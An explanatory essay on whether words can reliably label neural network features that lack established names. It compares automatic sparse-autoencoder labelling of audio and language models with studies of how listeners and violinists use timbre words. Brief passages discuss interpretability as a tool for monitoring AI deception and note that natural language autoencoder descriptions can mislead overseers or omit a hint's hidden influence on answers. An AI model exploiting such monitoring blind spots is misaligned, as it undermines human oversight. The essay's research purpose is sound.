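# Can words reliably label neural network features that have no established name?

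## What a feature label is and what would make it reliable

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a piece of music, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The network learns this arithmetic in training, and nobody specifies what the numbers represent. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside the network that become active on some inputs and not on others. One feature may become active on text about Olympic athletes, another on the sound of a harpsichord. Researchers give each feature a label, which is a word, phrase or sentence describing what the feature responds to. A person can write the labels, but another AI model usually does, because networks have far more features than people could work through.

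Feature labels serve as an index. An auditor worried about deception looks up the feature labelled "deception" and watches when it becomes active. This only works if the auditor's understanding of the label matches how the feature behaves, which is hard to achieve when a feature responds to something people have no agreed word for. Listeners have much the same difficulty describing musical sounds, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how well they do it.

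### Features and sparse autoencoders

The simplest candidate for a feature is a single unit, or neuron, which is one number in the list. But many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes briefly. According to this hypothesis, a network has more features than dimensions, so the features have to overlap. For example, a sheet of paper has only two dimensions, but it can hold three arrows at 120 degrees to each other, and if only one arrow is in use at a time, an observer can still tell which. Each arrow is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of the two underlying numbers. A network with thousands of numbers per layer has room for a great many such mixtures.

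A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding those directions. It is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activity as a few active features out of many, and to rebuild the original activity from them. Write $x$ for the list of numbers at one point in the network, $E$ for the encoder, which turns $x$ into feature values, and $D$ for the decoder, which turns the feature values back into an approximation of $x$. In the form that Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) give in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, training looks for the $E$ and $D$ that minimise

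$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\|x - D(E(x))\|_2^2 + \lambda \|E(x)\|_1\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over many samples of activity. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the activity and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty: the sum of the sizes of all the feature values, times a constant $\lambda$ that sets the price of being active. Roughly, a feature earns a place in the description of $x$ only if it lowers the error by more than it costs.

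The penalty also makes feature values too small. Once the rebuilt activity is nearly perfect, shrinking every value slightly adds almost nothing to the squared error but still reduces the penalty. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) describes this "shrinkage problem" and a common remedy, the Top-K SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used SAEs with 16,384 features each, of which about 10 to 20 were active at a time.

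A network can be divided into features in more than one way. SAEs that differ only in their random starting point do not all find the same features, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features which reappear from run to run also get labels that predict their activity better. Some poor labels may therefore belong to features that were partly accidents of training. An SAE may not be needed at all. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that plain neurons in one type of layer give as sparse a description as SAE features do. The definition of a feature therefore covers both directions and units, and the labelling problem is the same for either.

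### From examples to a label

An SAE produces a numbered list of features without names. *SAGE* (2025) defines explaining a feature as describing, in ordinary language, the input patterns that cause it to activate. Researchers usually start by running a large collection of texts or sound clips through the network and recording how strongly the feature responds to each. They then show a language model the top-activating examples, the inputs on which the feature is most active, and ask what they have in common. The answer, usually a short phrase, becomes the label. Often a second model then scores the label by using it to predict which further inputs will activate the feature.

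How well a feature can be labeled depends on what it responds to, and there are three cases to distinguish. In the easiest, the feature responds to something that has a standard name. Singh and colleagues extracted features from a music-generating network and called one of them "Baroque Harpsichord". Musicians know what that means, but even this label is approximate, because the feature also responds to similar cues in Baroque string music.

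The same network had a feature for bell-like sounds that beat. Beating is the regular pulsing heard when two tones very close in pitch alternately reinforce and cancel each other. No single word describes bell-like sounds that do this, so the researchers wrote "Oscillating Bell-like Timbres". Readers have to work out the meaning from the parts, and they may disagree about how bell-like the sound has to be or whether a slow wobble counts.

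The hardest features to label are those whose examples people perceive as uniform but cannot describe. *Metaphors We Listen With*, by the Queen Mary University of London research group COMMA, summarises an experiment that offers evidence that people can hear more than they can describe. Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas asked listeners to judge how similar pairs of electronic sounds were, and musicians and people used to synthesisers organised the sounds differently from everyone else. But when listeners rated the sounds on 27 adjectives, the groups gave remarkably similar answers. The researchers suggest that the sounds had attributes which the adjectives may not capture. The experienced listeners may instead have heard the same attributes as everyone else and weighted them differently, so the evidence is only suggestive.

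The bell-like feature and the indescribable one are both unnamed features, meaning that there is no agreed word for their content. A labelling model will still produce a fluent phrase for each.

### Four tests of a reliable label

In the theory of measurement, reliability means that a repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity means that it measures what it should. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) observe this distinction in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study of the scores that labels receive, and treat reliability as a precondition for any claim of validity. Somebody who relies on a label in the everyday sense needs some of both. Four tests cover what such a person needs:

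1. Repetition: the same labeller, asked again about the same feature, gives the same label.
2. Convergence: different labellers, working separately, arrive at the same label.
3. Reader: a person or model that has only the label can pick out the inputs on which the feature becomes active.
4. Transfer: the label still works after translation into another language, or when it passes to a different audience, say from musicians to people who play no instrument.

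The repetition and convergence tests assess only the labellers. With human judges, they measure self-consistency and between-person agreement, respectively. Both are hard to apply when the labels are free phrases, because someone has to decide when two phrases count as the same. A common shortcut is to have a model compute how similar the wordings are. But van der Ben and colleagues found that labels stayed similar while their scores varied widely. Scores for the same feature changed when they drew a fresh random set of activating examples. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that reflects lasting differences between features. It stayed below 0.35 on all four scoring methods and both networks they tried, and they regard anything under 0.5 as poor. So two labels can be worded similarly and still have very different evidence behind them.

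The reader test matters most, since people write labels for somebody to use. A sensible label can also fail this test without anyone noticing. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label was true of the examples, since "Hates" is such a verb, but it was far too broad, and texts written to fit it failed to activate the feature.

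A label can also be accurate without distinguishing its feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, re-examined 722 features that human experts had labelled by hand and found that 101 of them had the label "plural nouns". This happened because the labels were short, three words on average, not because the experts were careless. Some of them added notes such as "scientific contexts" or "multiple languages". A reader with such a label might well be able to pick out a feature's inputs from random text, but not from inputs for the other hundred features. The reader test is therefore harder when the alternatives are inputs for similar features. Unnamed features probably need this harder version, because a vague phrase fits many similar features.

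The transfer test in effect repeats the reader test with different readers or different wording, using the same feature and inputs. If an English speaker applies "warm" to one set of sounds and a Greek speaker applies its dictionary equivalent to another, the label fails, even if it worked well in English.

A label can pass one of these tests and fail another. Karne looked up a feature in Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, that two AI labellers had independently described as "Olympic athletes" and "Olympic athletes and comebacks". That is about as much agreement as one can expect from freely worded labels. The feature became active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, in Russian and in Serbian written in Latin letters. It did not become active on the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic letters, even though a fixed rule converts text between Serbian's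 two alphabets without loss. Anyone using the label to pick out inputs that activate the feature would have wrongly included the Cyrillic sentence.

This was not an isolated case. In a late layer of the network, features with labels of this kind missed 7.3% of English sentences after rewording, but 30.1% of the same content in Serbian. Karne chose features that were active on both the English and Russian versions, which favors those languages, and so treats the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets is free of this bias, and there the features missed 25.6% in Latin letters and 34.6% in Cyrillic. Karne translated the inputs but left the labels in English, so the experiment bears on the reader test and not the transfer test. "Olympic athletes" is a good name, but it held over too limited a range of inputs. An unnamed feature can have this problem in addition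 to lacking a word.

### Why timbre is a useful comparison

Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two sounds of equal pitch, loudness and duration, such as the same note played equally loudly and for the same time on a violin and a flute. The formal definition, in the Acoustical Society of America (ASA) Standards entry *timbre*, also requires the two sounds to come from the same place. The entry adds that people often specify timbre with adjectives such as bright or dull. This defines timbre by exclusion. *The Present, Past, and Future of Timbre Research* (Siedenburg, Saitis and McAdams, 2019) quotes the psychologist Albert Bregman, who called timbre an "ill-defined wastebasket category" and thought the field needed a better vocabulary.

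Listeners can compare, recognise and remember timbres without naming them, as Saitis and Weinzierl (2019) point out in *The Semantics of Timbre*, a review of research on how people talk about sound. The differences they hear range from the large difference between a bassoon and a piano to the small change when a bassoonist articulates a note in another way. Describing these differences is harder, because people have no specific sensory vocabulary for sound and borrow words from other senses. Saitis, Weinzierl and colleagues (2020), in *Timbre semantics through the lens of crossmodal correspondences*, list 16 of these borrowed words, called descriptors: ten from sight (including bright, dark and hollow), five from touch (including rough and warm) and one, sweet, from taste. Rousseau was already sorting instruments by harshness and softness, dullness and brightness in the eighteenth century,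 and he concluded that the harpsichord was both dull and harsh, the worst combination.

Some descriptors are not borrowed from another sense. Some, like buzzing, imitate the sound, and others, like rich or complex, are abstract. Saitis and Weinzierl describe a study by Lemaitre and colleagues in which untrained listeners grouped everyday sounds mainly by what had made them, and used metaphor or vocal imitation when they could not identify the source. This seems much like the step from "harpsichord" to "bell-like sounds that beat", where one uses the standard name if there is one and otherwise says what the thing resembles.

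Timbre, like an unnamed feature, involves fine distinctions that people have only makeshift words to describe. Researchers can ask listeners to apply descriptors to sounds, separately ask them how different two sounds are without mentioning any descriptors, and check the first set of answers against the second. In a network, they can check the words against the feature's recorded activity. The experiments on timbre are also close to the four tests. Psychologists have asked people to rate the same sounds twice, compared raters with each other, and run the same study in two languages. In a 1998 study that Saitis and Weinzierl also describe, Wake and Asahi ran something very like a reader test. One person heard a sound and described it to a partner, who imagined the sound from the description, then heard the real one and judged how close the two were.

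The comparison has limits, mostly because timbre is easier to label than a network feature. All hearing people perceive timbre and grow up with some shared words for it, and musicians teach their students a more settled vocabulary. A network feature may correspond to nothing that anyone perceives, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that machines do have concepts humans lack. Someone who doubts what "bright" means can listen to a bright sound, but when a feature matches no human perception, even going through the examples one by one may not help.

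Timbre words and feature labels also differ in what makes them correct. Timbre, according to Siedenburg and colleagues, exists in the mind of the listener and not in the audio signal. If practically everyone hears a sound as rough, it makes little sense to say they are all mistaken. A feature is a fact about a network, so every labeller can be wrong about it at once, as with the Olympic athletes. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence for a feature label than for a timbre word. However, one can always test a feature label by feeding the network another input and checking whether the feature becomes active, which is more definite than any experiment on listeners.

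The labellers also differ, since the timbre experiments studied people and AI models write most feature labels. A model may well repeat its own labels more exactly than a person does, or share habits of phrasing with other models. The human evidence should therefore count for less when judging whether AI labellers repeat their own labels or agree with each other, and for more on the reader and transfer tests when the reader is a person.

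With those reservations, the evidence from timbre can cast doubt on feature labels more easily than it can support them. If people who hear the same sounds and share a language still cannot use a word in the same way, anyone who expects short phrases to work better for unnamed features needs to explain why. Success with timbre would be weaker evidence, because it might depend on shared hearing and training, and unnamed features have no equivalent.

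## How an AI model turns a feature's examples into words

An unnamed feature can be lost or given a misleading label at any step from recording a network's activity to writing the final label. The harpsichord and bell features came from MusicGen, an open music-generating network from Meta. It is a useful example because Singh and colleagues, who presented their study at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, hoped to find patterns that musicians have no settled words for.

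Two studies from February 2026 used similar procedures on other audio networks. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) labelled features of Whisper and HuBERT, which process speech. *AR&D* (Faisal, Ta and colleagues, 2026) labelled features of Qwen2-Audio, a language model that also accepts sound.

### Recording the activity

MusicGen represents music as a sequence of tokens, each covering about 20 milliseconds. Singh and colleagues used about 160,000 clips, most of them around ten seconds long, and recorded activity at five layers in both a large and a small version of the network. They left out the text prompts that normally specify what MusicGen should compose, because they were looking for patterns that are hard to put into words and prompts are already verbal.

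They then trained four SAEs on each of the ten layers. Each SAE had either 4 or 32 times as many features as its layer had numbers, and at most 32 or 100 features could be active at once. The largest SAE had 65,536 features, and the sizes of all 40 add up to about 1.1 million features.

Nobody can make much of 20 milliseconds of music, so the researchers gave each feature a single value per clip, its mean activity:

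$$\bar{a} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_T}{T}$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the feature's values at the $T$ successive moments of the clip. Averaging them discards the timing, so a feature that is active throughout a steady hum can get the same value as one that is strongly active only briefly at each drum stroke.

### Discarding features before labelling

Next, the researchers discarded every feature that was active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of a held-out set of clips. They thought the rare features offered too little evidence and the common ones were probably too diffuse to interpret. They call these thresholds heuristic. This left 4,697 features, less than half a percent of the total, and half of those came from a single SAE on an early layer of the large network. Many of the discarded features probably never became active, so the figure does not show how many real concepts the filter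 removed.

The thresholds probably remove a larger share of unnamed features than of named ones, although they depend on how often a feature is active and a common sound may also lack a name. People have had less occasion to name a sound that occurs in one clip out of 200. The upper limit causes a different problem, because the researchers counted any value above zero as active. A feature for an unnamed quality that varies by degree, as brightness and roughness do, could be faintly active in half of all music and strongly active in a little of it, and the 25% limit would remove it.

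Faisal and colleagues filtered by coherence, keeping the 5,000 features whose examples were most alike. They took the four clips that best represented each feature and the four that represented it least, and measured the similarity within each group using CLAP, a language-audio embedding (a model that places texts and sounds in one space, so that a sound ends up near its caption). The score was

$$m = \frac{E_H - E_L}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

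where $E_H$ is the average similarity between pairs of the best clips, $E_L$ is the same for the worst clips, $\sigma$ is the typical spread of these similarities, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature scores well if its best clips resemble each other and its worst clips do not.

This seems a sensible way to remove noise, but because CLAP learned from captions, the filter could also remove features whose examples sound alike in a way that captions leave out. Suppose a feature responds to a particular rate of wavering, and its best clips are a violin, a siren and a singer. A listener might well hear what they share. The captions CLAP learned from would mostly mention the source of each sound, so CLAP may place the clips far apart. The feature would then look incoherent and never reach the labeller. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

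### Picking the examples

For each surviving feature, Singh and colleagues chose the ten clips with the highest mean activity. They knew that extreme examples may be untypical, but a longer list would include clips on which the feature is barely active, so they compromised on ten. If a feature is active in 2,000 clips, its label rests on only the top 0.5%. This is a particular problem when the feature tracks a graded quality such as brightness. The brightest sounds in a collection might all be cymbals, and the label "cymbals" would fit those examples but describe the feature poorly.

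Labellers can also look at examples that activate the feature more weakly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of language models, describes a set-up with up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's activity range. If the weak examples include a bright violin and a bright voice, the label "cymbals" no longer fits.

Faisal and colleagues also objected that ranking clips by mean activity can let a short, strong burst outweigh a sound that lasts. They therefore multiplied the mean by the share of the clip during which the feature is active. If a feature has the value 1 throughout one clip, and the value 12 for a tenth of another and 0 for the rest, the second clip has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1. After multiplication, the second clip scores 0.12 and the first still scores 1.

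Faisal and colleagues compared the labels with the known names of a collection of everyday sounds. F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if labels are wrong or names are missing, was 0.60 with the combined score and 0.42 with the mean alone. However, the combined score favours sounds that last. For a feature that detects the instant a string is plucked, the highest-scoring clips would be full of rapid plucking, and a labeller could easily conclude that the feature detects speed.

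Aparin and colleagues cut out the moments when a feature was active and spliced them into two-second chunks, so they didn't have to choose between whole clips. This removes the need to work out which part of a recording matters, but it also removes the sound before and after each moment. For example, one HuBERT feature becomes active when speech begins. The researchers found it by averaging pictures of the sound around its active moments, which preserves the surrounding sound. A spliced chunk for this feature would contain many speech onsets but little of the preceding silence needed to recognise them as onsets.

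### Putting the examples into words

Singh and colleagues joined the ten clips in random order and sent them to Gemini Flash 1.5, a Google model that accepts audio. They asked it what musical feature all the clips shared. Gemini had to return a list of concepts, each with a name, a short description and a confidence between 0 and 1, and then a name, summary and confidence for the whole set. The researchers estimate that human labelling would have required about 18 hours of listening for one large SAE, even if only 1% of its features needed labels.

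The prompt called for specific answers and gave examples of possible concepts, including genres, instruments, recording techniques and "more nuanced musical ideas", as illustrations only. But the required format had a field for an overall name and no way to reply that the clips shared something without a name. Gemini could at most give a poor name with low confidence. The request for concise names made this worse, since an unnamed feature may need a long description more than other features do.

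The second source of labels was Essentia, an open-source library for audio analysis. Its classifiers choose from fixed lists of tags for genres, moods, instruments and general musical terms. Singh and colleagues took the two to four highest-ranked tags from each of six classifiers, giving up to 18 candidate labels per feature. A classifier always ranks some tag highest, even when nothing on its list fits. For the bell-like sounds that beat, it might offer "bell" and "ambient" but leave out the beating, which Gemini could have described in a phrase.

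The other two studies converted the sound into captions before labeling the feature. Aparin and colleagues had one model write a caption for each chunk, then asked GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to merge the captions. Faisal and colleagues had an audio model describe four clips in detail, then asked Llama-3-70B, Meta's language model, for the sound-related concept the captions had in common. In both cases the model that wrote the label received only text, so the label could not include any quality missing from the captions.

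In AudioSAE, a feature that responded to the sound "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking". Another feature responded to the vowel "A". Its audio chunks were of various people making that sound, and Aparin and colleagues report that the captioning model could caption them as ordinary conversation. They attribute these errors to the captioning model, which was trained mostly on music and general sounds, and note that their recordings were mainly speech, which also pushed labels towards speech.

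The network still contained this information. When the researchers instead lined up the features with transcripts of the recordings, they could match features to individual speech sounds. In 92% of moments for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT, at least one active feature had the correct speech sound assigned to it. This is a lenient standard, since the other active features could be wrong. Turning the examples into words lost even "ba", which is easy to write down, so a quality with no spelling or name is less likely to be captured.

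Even a labeller that hears everything has to decide what ten mixed clips have in common. If eight of them contain a guitar, it may choose "guitar", even if the feature responds to a ringing quality that the other two clips have without one. The labels in the MusicGen study show how hard such mistakes are to detect. A feature labelled "Wind-Dominated Folk Drone" and one from a deeper layer labelled "Eastern European Folk Wind Music" shared five of their ten clips. Singh and colleagues suggest that the deeper layer may build a style out of a simpler sound. They may be right, but the five clips that differed might also have led Gemini to choose different words. Relabelling both features several times with different clips would help to decide between these explanations.

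In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) call automatic characterisation of audio features "limited" and map features to acoustic properties such as pitch and loudness.

### What the listeners rated

Singh and colleagues tested their labels on 80 people, 40 for each method. Each participant judged ten features, for a total of 400 per method. For each feature, they heard three clips, chose from five options the one that best described what the clips had in common, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They could also write their own label. Mean confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia's labels and 3.19 for Gemini's. The paper reports that 71% of the Essentia ratings and 47% of the Gemini ratings were above 4, which presumably means 4 or higher, since the averages would otherwise be hard to explain.

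Singh and colleagues' result is weaker than their conclusion that tags from classifiers "may be more reliable in practice". They measured how confident people were in a label they had just picked while listening to the clips. The options were candidate labels for the feature, so the test had no wrong answers. Somebody who hears three rock tracks and picks "rock" can be completely confident, even though the label may also fit thousands of clips on which the feature is inactive. Broad tags have an advantage in such a test, which could account for some of Essentia's lead.

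The test cannot show whether a reader could identify a feature from its label alone, because the participants always heard the clips. It also cannot show whether different listeners would agree. Forty people judged ten features each, which makes 400 judgements, so each feature apparently had only one listener per method.

Faisal and colleagues came closer to testing convergence. Expert annotators listened to the clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts, wrote their own descriptions, and rated the automatic names from 0 to 5. The automatic names averaged 4.29, compared with 2.13 for names that came from the network's raw activity without an SAE. They were also close to the experts' own wording, scoring 0.92 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. This is good evidence that the names summed up the clips. But the experts heard the same clips that were used to produce the names, and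 the concepts came from features that had already passed the coherence filter. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about features that are hard to name, most of which the filter may have removed.

For the human check in *AudioSAE*, the researchers inspected the strongest examples themselves. This was enough to catch the "ba" error because they already knew what the sound was.

### Features that the researchers named themselves

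Singh and colleagues describe four features as coherent to the ear but poorly covered by existing terms: the bell-like one, "Electronic Beeps and Boops", "Single Instrument, Single Note" and "Romantic Poppy MIDI Piano". These are the study's best examples of unnamed features, but the researchers labelled all four by hand after listening closely. The labels therefore show what people can come up with and are not evidence that Gemini or Essentia can do the same.

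The labels have different weaknesses. "Electronic Beeps and Boops" covers a variety of synthetic tones and glitches, and its boundaries are unclear. "Single Instrument, Single Note" is clear, but it describes an arrangement and leaves the kind of sound open, so a labeller that checks for instruments or genres could miss it. "Romantic Poppy MIDI Piano" names a style, but the researchers think the feature picks up side effects of computer-made piano music, such as rigid timing and unusually even loudness. A reader with only the label would probably look for sentimental piano pieces, including ones by live pianists. The researchers' longer description is better here, and other unnamed features may also need a couple of sentences rather than a four-word label.

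Another experiment in the same study tested whether people could recognise features without labels. The researchers steered MusicGen by adding a feature's direction to its activity while it composed. They then asked ten listeners which of three clips best matched an example of the feature. One clip was made with the feature's direction, one with a random direction and one with no change. The listeners picked the right clip 66 times out of 100, compared with about 33 expected from guessing. The experiment used the 50 features that responded best to steering, so the figure is not typical. But it shows that people can recognise at least some features by ear, so if a label for one of those features fails, the problem is its wording.

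### Describing activity without examples

Newer methods skip the examples and have a language model describe the network's internal activity directly. In principle, this avoids the filtering, the extreme clips and the mixed sets. All of the methods below deal with text models, and none has yet been tested in a comparable way on music.

In the simplest version, *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a single feature's direction into a language model's activity partway through its layers, add a fixed request for an explanation, and train the later layers to answer with the feature's label. They argue that labels based on examples are superficial, because such labels describe what the examples share and may miss what the feature represents. Yet their training labels come from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features, and other models wrote those labels from top-activating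 examples. A judge model removed labels that were vague or whose examples had no clear common pattern. The same kind of filter produced the test sets, so features that are hard to name were largely missing from both training and testing.

Even with this advantage, the best version agreed with the existing label for only 56.1% of features in the strictest general test set. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not make a label correct. A new and better description of an unnamed feature would count as a failure because it would disagree with the existing label.

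In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models in much the same way and compared them with a simple alternative, which finds the most similar feature in the training data and copies its label. On 1,550 new features, a judge gave the trained model 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the existing labels, and copying got 58.5. Copying worked fairly well, but the model had learned to do more than reuse old labels. Its labels also predicted the features' activity about as well as the labels it had learned from, or slightly better (45.1 against 43.3), so the quality of individual training labels doesn't strictly limit the model's own. A model that sees thousands of labels can probably average out their errors. But averaging won't correct the errors if labellers consistently choose a familiar word over an accurate one.

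Other methods describe all of a network's activity at one point in a text, where many features are active at once. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models on about a million examples to answer questions about such activity. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that such a model can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that, as any reader could. Training also requires questions with known answers, which nobody has for an unnamed feature.

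A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no such answers. In the version by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one model, the verbaliser $V$, turns activity $h$ into a text $z$, and another, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover $h$ from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\|h - R(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

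This resembles the reconstruction error of an SAE, with a passage of English in place of the feature values. It seems promising for unnamed features because the verbaliser is rewarded for any text that conveys the activity, and the text can be several paragraphs long.

The formula does not require the text to make sense to people. When the researchers started from two plain copies of the network, the verbaliser produced nonsense, so they first trained it to summarise the preceding text, using example summaries by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Later training adds a penalty for drifting from this way of writing. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the summaries and the penalty keep the output in fluent English, which the reconstruction goal alone would not do. They also discourage the verbaliser from developing a private word for something English has no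 word for, although people could not read such a word anyway.

An NLA clearly learns to express more than the summaries it starts from. From the summaries, the reconstructor can recover about 30 to 40% of the variation in activity, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80%. Translating the finished texts into French reduces recovery only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by writers with nine native languages and tested the model Qwen3-8B with questions about attributes such as the writer's native language. Under almost every phrasing of the question, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activity than from the essays. Descriptions can therefore bring out things that the model does not report when it reads the text. But native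 languages have names, so the experiment does not show that the method can convey something that lacks one.

Other results suggest that an NLA's starting point strongly influences what its descriptions say. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites an experiment in which an NLA that started out making implausible claims reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard one, although a judge found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. Denamganaï also proves that the reconstruction score cannot detect such problems. If the verbaliser swapped "bright" and "dull" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would stay the same even though human readers would be misled. This is a serious problem for unnamed features, because readers have no independent idea of what the description should say.

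Denamganaï then tested what readers could get from real NLA descriptions, on a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect. For the network Qwen2.5-7B, automatic readers scored between 58 and 74% at identifying which conversation a description came from. When a language model had to tell a true account of the conversation from similar false ones, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for a second network. With the transcript, it scored between 92 and 100%. So the descriptions often helped readers identify a conversation but mostly failed to help them tell true accounts from similar false ones, even for content that has ordinary names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar pattern, with broad themes right more often than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a specific source that did not appear in the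 passage.

Descriptions can also leave out things that English has words for. In another of Denamganaï's experiments, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused a network's answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple statistical test could detect the hint's influence in the network's activity, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned it. The verbaliser first learned from summaries of what a text is about, and such summaries don't cover a hint's effect on an answer.

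## Whether listeners agree on what timbre words mean

A labeller may correctly identify what a feature's examples have in common and still choose a word that the reader understands differently. How often this happens with timbre words depends on the word, the people and how similar the sounds are. Violinists are a good group to start with. They spend decades on one instrument and learn a large vocabulary for its sound from teachers and violin makers, so if they disagree about a word, lack of practice is unlikely to be the reason.

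### Which violin is the rich one?

In *Perceptual evaluation of violins* (Saitis, Giordano and colleagues, 2012), 20 experienced players ranked eight violins, priced from $1,300 to $65,000, by preference. The players wore dark sunglasses in dim light, which made it hard to recognise an instrument by its varnish. They used their own bows and played whatever they liked. Each player ranked the set five times, then five more times three to seven days later.

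The researchers compared the violinists' preference rankings using the concordance correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Rankings by the same violinist correlated at 0.903 on average, while rankings by different violinists correlated at 0.017, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The 0.903 average probably overstates how consistent the players were. The researchers averaged the correlations using Fisher's transformation, a standard method that stretches the scale near 1 and so gives nearly perfect correlations a lot of weight. For example, correlations of 0.5 and 0.99 have an ordinary mean of 0.745 but a Fisher average of 0.92. The most common correlations between two rankings by the same player were between 0.5 and 0.8. These values are still far above 0.017, so carelessness cannot explain why the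 players disagreed.

Preference is partly a matter of taste, so these results don't show whether violinists agree on what words mean. Some may have wanted a bright tone and others an instrument that was easy to play, or they may all have wanted much the same qualities but disagreed about which violins had them. To find out, the researchers had 13 players rate ten violins three times each on six scales: ease of playing, response, richness, balance across the strings, dynamic range (the span from soft to loud) and preference. A short phrase explained each scale. For instance, a rich sound was "rich in harmonics and overtones", meaning the higher frequencies that sound together with a note's lowest one.

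Preference ratings by different players correlated at 0.071. Agreement about richness and the other qualities was above zero on every scale, but not significantly different from agreement about preference. Within each player's own ratings, however, richness and preference were closely related, with an average correlation of 0.719 after the researchers controlled for the other scales. The corresponding correlation with preference was 0.337 for dynamic range and close to zero for the remaining qualities.

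The 13 players agreed that richness matters but disagreed about which violins were rich. A dealer who knew they all wanted a rich sound would still not know which violin to show them. Similarly, someone who has only a feature's label would not know which inputs the feature responds to.

Even the agreement that richness matters may come partly from language, because "rich" is a word of praise. A player who has decided that a violin is good may call it rich for that reason, which would produce the same correlation even after the influence of the other scales was removed.

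Some of the disagreement in this experiment was also noise. A player's repeated preference ratings correlated at only 0.414, and different players are unlikely to agree more closely than that. The researchers suggest that the players had less chance to settle on their answers because they rated each violin three times instead of ten, had six scales to think about and judged one violin at a time. Still, the correlation between players was 0.071, well below the 0.414 for a single player's repeated ratings.

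A more serious difficulty is that the players may not have been judging the same thing. A violinist hears an instrument but also feels it through the chin, the left hand and the bow. Violinists also get different sounds from the same violin. For example, one who presses harder with the bow produces a brighter tone. Two players who disagreed about whether a violin was rich may both have described their own experience accurately.

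### What happened when the task was narrower

In *Effect of Task Constraints on the Perceptual Evaluation of Violins* (2015), Saitis, Scavone and colleagues tried to reduce these differences. They asked 16 violinists to compare the richness of five violins side by side by playing eight neighbouring notes on the lowest string, at a fixed speed and with full bow strokes. Agreement between players rose to 0.31, and self-consistency was 0.70. When the same players judged richness from the opening solo of a Bruch concerto, which covers the violin's whole range, self-consistency fell to 0.44 and agreement to less than 0.2.

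Giving everybody the same narrow task therefore seems to increase agreement. The size of the effect is unclear, because the players always did the concerto after the eight notes and may have been tired. The comparison with the earlier experiments is even less exact, because this one had fewer violins and let the players compare them directly. Agreement of 0.31 is also not high for professionals and advanced amateurs judging a quality they consider central to their instrument.

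A few days later, the players listened through headphones to recordings of the eight notes and rated richness again. Each player was about as self-consistent as before, at 0.62, but agreement between players dropped to 0.02. Saitis and colleagues suggest that the recordings lacked cues that had helped the players tell the violins apart, possibly cues felt through their hands. If so, their agreement while playing was not based on sound alone. However, each player listened to recordings of their own playing, so no two players heard the same sounds.

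Willgoss and Walker avoided this problem by using recordings of one violinist playing 12 Stradivari and Guarneri violins. Fifteen music students and eight professional musicians rated them on 13 pairs of opposites, such as resonant and muffled. Saitis and colleagues reported in 2012 that the listeners showed little or no agreement, although Willgoss and Walker gave no figures. This suggests that listeners disagree about how to apply violin words even when they all hear the same thing, but without figures it is weak evidence.

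### One word with several meanings

The simplest explanation for violinists' disagreement about richness is that they mean different things by the word. In *Sounds like melted chocolate*, Saitis, Fritz and Scavone (2019) asked 34 violinists in an online survey what richness meant to them and how they would judge it. They divided the answers into 211 descriptions and sorted these by meaning. Of the descriptions, 42% concerned fullness, in words like "deep", "dense" and "complex", 18% concerned warmth and smoothness as opposed to harshness, and 15% concerned how strongly the violin resonates. The rest mentioned clarity, vibrato, responsiveness or balance, or expressed pleasure.

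These meanings can conflict. A player who thinks of richness as fullness might call a violin with many strong high harmonics rich because its sound is dense, while a player who thinks of richness as warmth might find the same violin harsh. The researchers in the 2012 experiment explained the word as "rich in harmonics and overtones", which should have favoured the first meaning, but agreement was still low. They did not also test the word without an explanation, so the phrase may have helped a little.

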